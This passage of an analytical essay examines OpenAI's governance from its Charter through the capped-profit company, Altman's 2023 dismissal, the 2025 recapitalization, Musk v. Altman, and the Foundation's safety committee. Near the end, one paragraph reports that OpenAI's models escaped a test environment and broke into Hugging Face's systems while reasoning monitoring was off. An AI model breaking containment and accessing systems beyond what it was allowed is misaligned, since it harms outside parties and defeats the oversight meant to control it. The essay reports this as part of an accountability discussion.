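The founding post contained no such promise. This promise strengthens the case for a nonprofit, because few companies could tell their shareholders that they would give up the race when AGI was close. But OpenAI itself judges which projects are safe enough to help. The trigger also depends on forecasting AGI two years ahead, although the founders argued in 2015 that nobody could predict when it would arrive.

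In April 2026 Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The report drew on a new statement, *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) left out the promise to step aside and wrote only that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The omission did not formally cancel the promise. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June, and Delaware's attorney general had made the Charter's principles a condition of approving OpenAI's restructuring, according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it would honour the commitment and to describe what it had done to prepare.

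The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, which made billions of dollars seem necessary. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, disputed this when she testified in Musk's lawsuit. She accepted that commercial AI products need huge amounts of computing power but said this computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

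The Charter gives her view some support, since OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. A nonprofit that studied safety and tested other laboratories' models could have done useful work with $135 million. But it would have had little influence over who reached AGI first, and Altman started OpenAI to have that influence. Donations were too small to fund the laboratory the founders wanted, but whether they should have wanted that kind of laboratory remains an open question.

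### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI (2019) announced its solution on 11 March 2019: OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could take investors' money and give employees a stake in its profits. Most of the staff moved into the partnership, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no role in running the business. They signed documents accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

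Two rules dealt with conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including any decision about payouts. At the start the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors.

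The partnership also capped what each investor could earn, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used on the day. If that stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the $2 billion above the cap. If it would have paid $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

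Some observers suggested in TechCrunch that a company with so high a cap might behave like any other AI start-up. The arithmetic supports this concern, since until a stake has returned 100 times its cost, an extra dollar of profit is worth as much to the investor as it would be anywhere else. OpenAI, however, expected that if it built AGI, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, and the cap would then send most of that wealth to the public. The cap was a reasonable way to share an enormous fortune, but it did little to protect OpenAI's earlier decisions from the pressure to make a profit.

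The 100-fold figure applied only to the first round. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects the public record, reports that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and that Altman described them in 2021 as "single digits now". A lower multiple can still allow a larger total payout if investors put in more money. For example, investors who put in $10 billion with a cap of five times can collect $50 billion before any excess goes to the nonprofit.

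The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The post's author could not find any acknowledgement of this change from OpenAI. If the increases compound, the cap would double in about four years, and an investor below it whose stake grows by less than 20% a year would never reach it. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

### Microsoft's investments

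Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, four months after the partnership began. This investment was not part of the round with the 100-fold cap. OpenAI said at the time that building a product would pay for computing but would mean "changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology and would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

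OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft covered only technology short of AGI. For years it included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, though Willison found that the clause appeared to end in April 2026. While it lasted, the clause protected the original idea where the founders thought it mattered most, by keeping investors from owning AGI, but it did not extend that protection to the models OpenAI was selling in the meantime.

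Microsoft's investments in OpenAI came to about $13 billion by 2023, according to *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an analysis by the private-company research firm Sacra. Microsoft was to take most of the profits until it had recovered that sum, and then a further share up to its own cap. It had no control over the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI now depended on it for most of its capital and much of its computing power. OpenAI had also become a product business after all, with revenue of about $1 billion that year. The new structure raised the money that donations could not, but it also gave OpenAI's staff and Microsoft strong reasons to care who ran the company.

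### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On paper, the board was very powerful. Neither investors nor employees could vote on who sat on it or who ran the company. In 2022 Altman had assured Musk by text message that the board could even "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two were Altman and Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day.

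Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. By then, Sutskever had expressed regret and voted to reinstate him. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

Witnesses at the 2026 trial supplied much of what the board had left out. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty and put it in a 52-page document. He had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He thought Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. According to Newsday, Toner said that Sutskever's approach to her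 was a starting point, and that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause".

Murati, who briefly became chief executive after the dismissal, described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also found him deceptive at times. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He criticised how the directors handled his removal.

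This testimony makes it harder to dismiss the board's concern as a pretext. Several people who worked closely with Altman shared that concern, and some directors complained specifically that he resisted their oversight. But the testimony does not show that Altman hid a particular danger from them, and the witnesses were recalling a bitter dispute more than two years later.

### Was the board's power real?

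On one reading, the board's power was nominal once staff and investors had money at stake, because it could dismiss the chief executive only if the employees accepted the decision. A charity can own code and control a company, but it can't stop researchers from leaving. Microsoft had the computers and was ready to hire the staff. If the directors had held firm, much of OpenAI's work might have moved to an ordinary company with no duty to humanity, a worse outcome by the directors' own standards.

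Musk had anticipated the employees' leverage in 2017, when he told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company on its way to AGI would matter much more than any individual. That may be true of one employee, but in 2023 nearly all of them threatened to leave together, and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

The other reading is that this board had real power and used it badly. Sutskever had prepared for a year, yet the directors gave employees and Microsoft almost no basis for judging the decision. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and called the affair "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The board also had no permanent successor ready. Better-prepared directors might have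 published examples of what they alleged, secured Murati's public support and spoken to Microsoft first.

The second reading explains why the board lost so quickly, and the first explains why it had so little room for mistakes. Nobody can say how many employees would have stayed if they had seen Sutskever's document. The letter also doesn't prove that they signed for the money, since many may have trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse. But the capped-profit design removed a safeguard that Altman had planned in 2015, the YC stock for researchers. From 2019 their wealth depended on OpenAI, so a decision that put the mission ahead of the company's value would reduce the wealth of the people whose cooperation the board needed.

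The founders' case required a board that could act against financial pressure when it mattered. In the first serious test of premise 6, the legal form let the directors dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. A conventional company's directors could also lose a fight like this. Sutskever, whose own stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News). Asked about money, he answered, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer."

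## The 2025 restructuring and the 2026 trial

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing the capped-profit company and ending the nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", according to the announcement quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have had no more say over OpenAI's AI than any other minority shareholder.

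OpenAI's reason was money, as in 2019. It wanted a structure that would let it "raise capital and attract and retain the talent needed" (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers later told a jury it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. That explains why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares to sell, but not why the nonprofit had to give up control. Ten months later, OpenAI got its ordinary shares with the nonprofit still choosing the directors.

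Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Not For Private Gain, whose members include a former OpenAI employee, pressed both to protect the nonprofit's role. According to LAist, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, went further and argued that OpenAI should transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, citing the health insurer Blue Cross of California as a precedent.

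OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Ten days later OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan in a letter to Bonta, writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with the law and that many of its critics' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, accepted in *Built to benefit everyone* that the talks with the attorneys general had improved the plan.

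OpenAI's own leaders had proposed to give up the nonprofit control on which the founders' argument depends. The nonprofit structure survived because outside officials were prepared to enforce it.

### Who controls the company now

OpenAI completed what it calls its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. It replaced the old claims on the capped-profit company with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC, whose returns are uncapped. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

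The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, which nobody else holds. This stock lets the Foundation's board appoint every company director and remove any of them. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission or sell the business.

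According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Even then, the Foundation would appoint the replacements. The threshold would fall if the Foundation sold shares or the company issued more. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, about 74% of the other shares would be enough.

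### The agreement with California

Neither attorney general opposed the restructuring in court, but both attached conditions. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, dated 27 October. The most important term is that on "safety and security issues", OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, which they would otherwise weigh against it.

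The memorandum also keeps the safety and security committee under the Foundation's board rather than the company's. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

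If the committee thinks a new model's safeguards are too weak, neither the committee nor the company's directors may count lost revenue as a reason to release it, even if the model would earn billions of dollars. But the directors can consider profit when they make decisions about prices or lobbying. So premise 3, that freedom from financial obligations lets people put the public first, remains as a legal rule only for decisions about safety.

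It is unclear how many decisions that covers. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and for the committee's powers it refers to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. In 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The Foundation has since lost that broader power, and now has no special right over AGI beyond its safety powers and its right to choose directors.

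The Foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up. The board must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its own rights. Bonta could use that time to prepare a lawsuit, but the memorandum doesn't let him veto the decision.

### What the nonprofit exchanged for its 26%

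Suppose, as a simplification, that the company turns out to be worth V and the capped claims of investors and employees total C. The new terms give the nonprofit more than the capped-profit terms would have if V is below about 1.35C, and less if V is above it. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received V − C if V was greater than C, and otherwise nothing. It now receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, which means V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35C.

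The table uses a C of $500 billion, purely as an illustration.

| Company's value (V) | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | nothing | $104 billion |
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms give the nonprofit much more if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but much less if it becomes the most valuable company in history, which is the outcome OpenAI had designed the cap for. In return, the Foundation gets resources it can start spending now. Taylor called this "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and someone who thinks the years before AGI matter most could reasonably prefer the new terms.

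The comparison leaves out several things. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price above that level. This restores some of what the Foundation gave up at very high valuations, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much. C would also have grown as new investors joined and as the cap rose by a reported 20% a year, leaving less for the nonprofit. Investors might also have put in less money under a cap, which would have made V smaller.

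Critics think the Foundation sold too cheaply. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He compared the deal to a mugging in which the mugger asks for all your money and settles for half. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than 50% of the shares. In response, OpenAI points to the Foundation's warrant for additional shares.

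Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, so Aguilar and Bracy are only partly right to object that no independent appraiser confirmed the price. But Jennings's announcement contains no valuation of what the nonprofit gave up, and Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair when he agreed not to object. Without knowing C or the terms of the warrant, outsiders can't tell whether 26% was a fair price.

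The exchange also changed the Foundation's incentives. Nearly all its wealth is now in the company it supervises, so a safety decision that lowers the share price also leaves it less to give away. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed. This seems overstated, since OpenAI says the warrant depends on the share price after 15 years, which rewards lasting value more than a fast start. The old terms were also flawed, because they paid the nonprofit almost nothing unless OpenAI became enormous.

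### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI, sued in federal court, accusing Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives assets for a charitable purpose, and the holder must use them for that purpose. Unjust enrichment means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

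Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had donated without conditions. They also pointed to the 2017 fight over control, and said he sued only after starting a competing AI company, xAI.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that he had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. The jury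 was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and said that substantial evidence supported it.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the jury's finding substantive and "not a technical decision." He was partly right, because the jurors heard three weeks of evidence and rejected Musk's account of when his claims arose. But the finding doesn't support Savitt's further claim that the jury had shown OpenAI to be a mission-driven nonprofit, because it is just as consistent with a breach in 2019 as with no breach at all. Nobody has ruled on whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI's leaders breached one.

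Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling had emerged by early December 2026. If he wins, he will probably get to argue the question the jury never reached.

The attorneys general can still act whatever happens to Musk's claims. Bonta reserved all his rights in the memorandum. His office has also confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, according to Aguilar and Bracy, members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that the coalition urged him during the trial to revisit the deal in light of the new evidence.

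### The Foundation's grants

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This included $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, roughly 0.025% of the value of those interests.

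This comparison is harsh, because the Foundation had owned the shares for only two months and could not spend them like cash. Its plans for 2026 were much larger. In March it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and it had already committed $25 billion, without a timetable, to curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. In September Not For Private Gain calculated that $1 billion was less than 1% of the Foundation's stake, by then worth close to $200 billion. The law would require a private foundation to spend 5% a year. Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, which makes this pace of spending hard to reconcile with Taylor's talk of resources before AGI arrives.

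### The board and the safety committee

Large grants would not show that the nonprofit form binds the company, however. That requires the Foundation's directors to be willing to overrule the company's board, and by autumn 2026 nine of the eleven also sat on that board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. But if the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for neglecting the mission, those nine would be judging their own board.

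The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed on 9 September 2026. The memorandum required at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Read strictly, this might mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board, in which case appointing Christiano did not meet the requirement. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) accepts that it did, but calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote the report card, since it sent Bonta a letter in May 2026 and the report card describes a letter to him from that month as its writers' own.

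Christiano's appointment deserves more credit than that. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise. An outsider who knows the technical risks is probably more useful on safety than a sitting director who only gave up a second seat, though Christiano has just one of eleven votes.

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its power comes from the trial. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. Premise 6 predicts this. But without the dates and reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the committee resisted serious commercial pressure or asked for a few more days of testing.

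A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped, and the software that monitors models' reasoning was not running. OpenAI paused some training and said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but it has not said publicly what the committee knew beforehand. The committee can stop dangerous work only if it learns of the danger in time, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that they had any dedicated staff.

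### "Safely" in the tax filings

The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, but those filings only summarise the mission. The memorandum preserves it in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and on the day of the restructuring Jennings described it as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Dropping the word therefore did not remove the nonprofit's legal duty. It was still a poor choice, because the filings tell the public what the charity is for, and the company was asking regulators to trust it on safety during the same period.

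### Private stakes and the share listing

The report card's complaints about private interests bear more directly on premise 3. The report card lists Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as shareholders in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Lia Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to look into the deal. How serious the conflict is depends on what the three disclosed and who approved the contract. Still, the founders' argument relied on a nonprofit's leaders having no financial interest in its decisions, and neither the old structure nor the new one guarantees that.

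With ordinary shares, OpenAI could also sell stock to the public. It had filed initial paperwork for a listing by July 2026, and in September Not For Private Gain cited reports of a sale in 2027 or sooner. Aguilar and Bracy put the company's value in such a sale as high as $1 trillion. They asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, to make OpenAI disclose that a charity controls the company and may put its mission ahead of returns.

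Their warning to investors and their coalition's complaint that the mission has too little protection can both be right if the Foundation has strong powers that its directors seldom use. Investors might then pay a share price that assumes the directors will never use them. Anyone who later halted a major release would then face a falling share price and angry shareholders, as well as the staff and partners who defeated the board in 2023. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.
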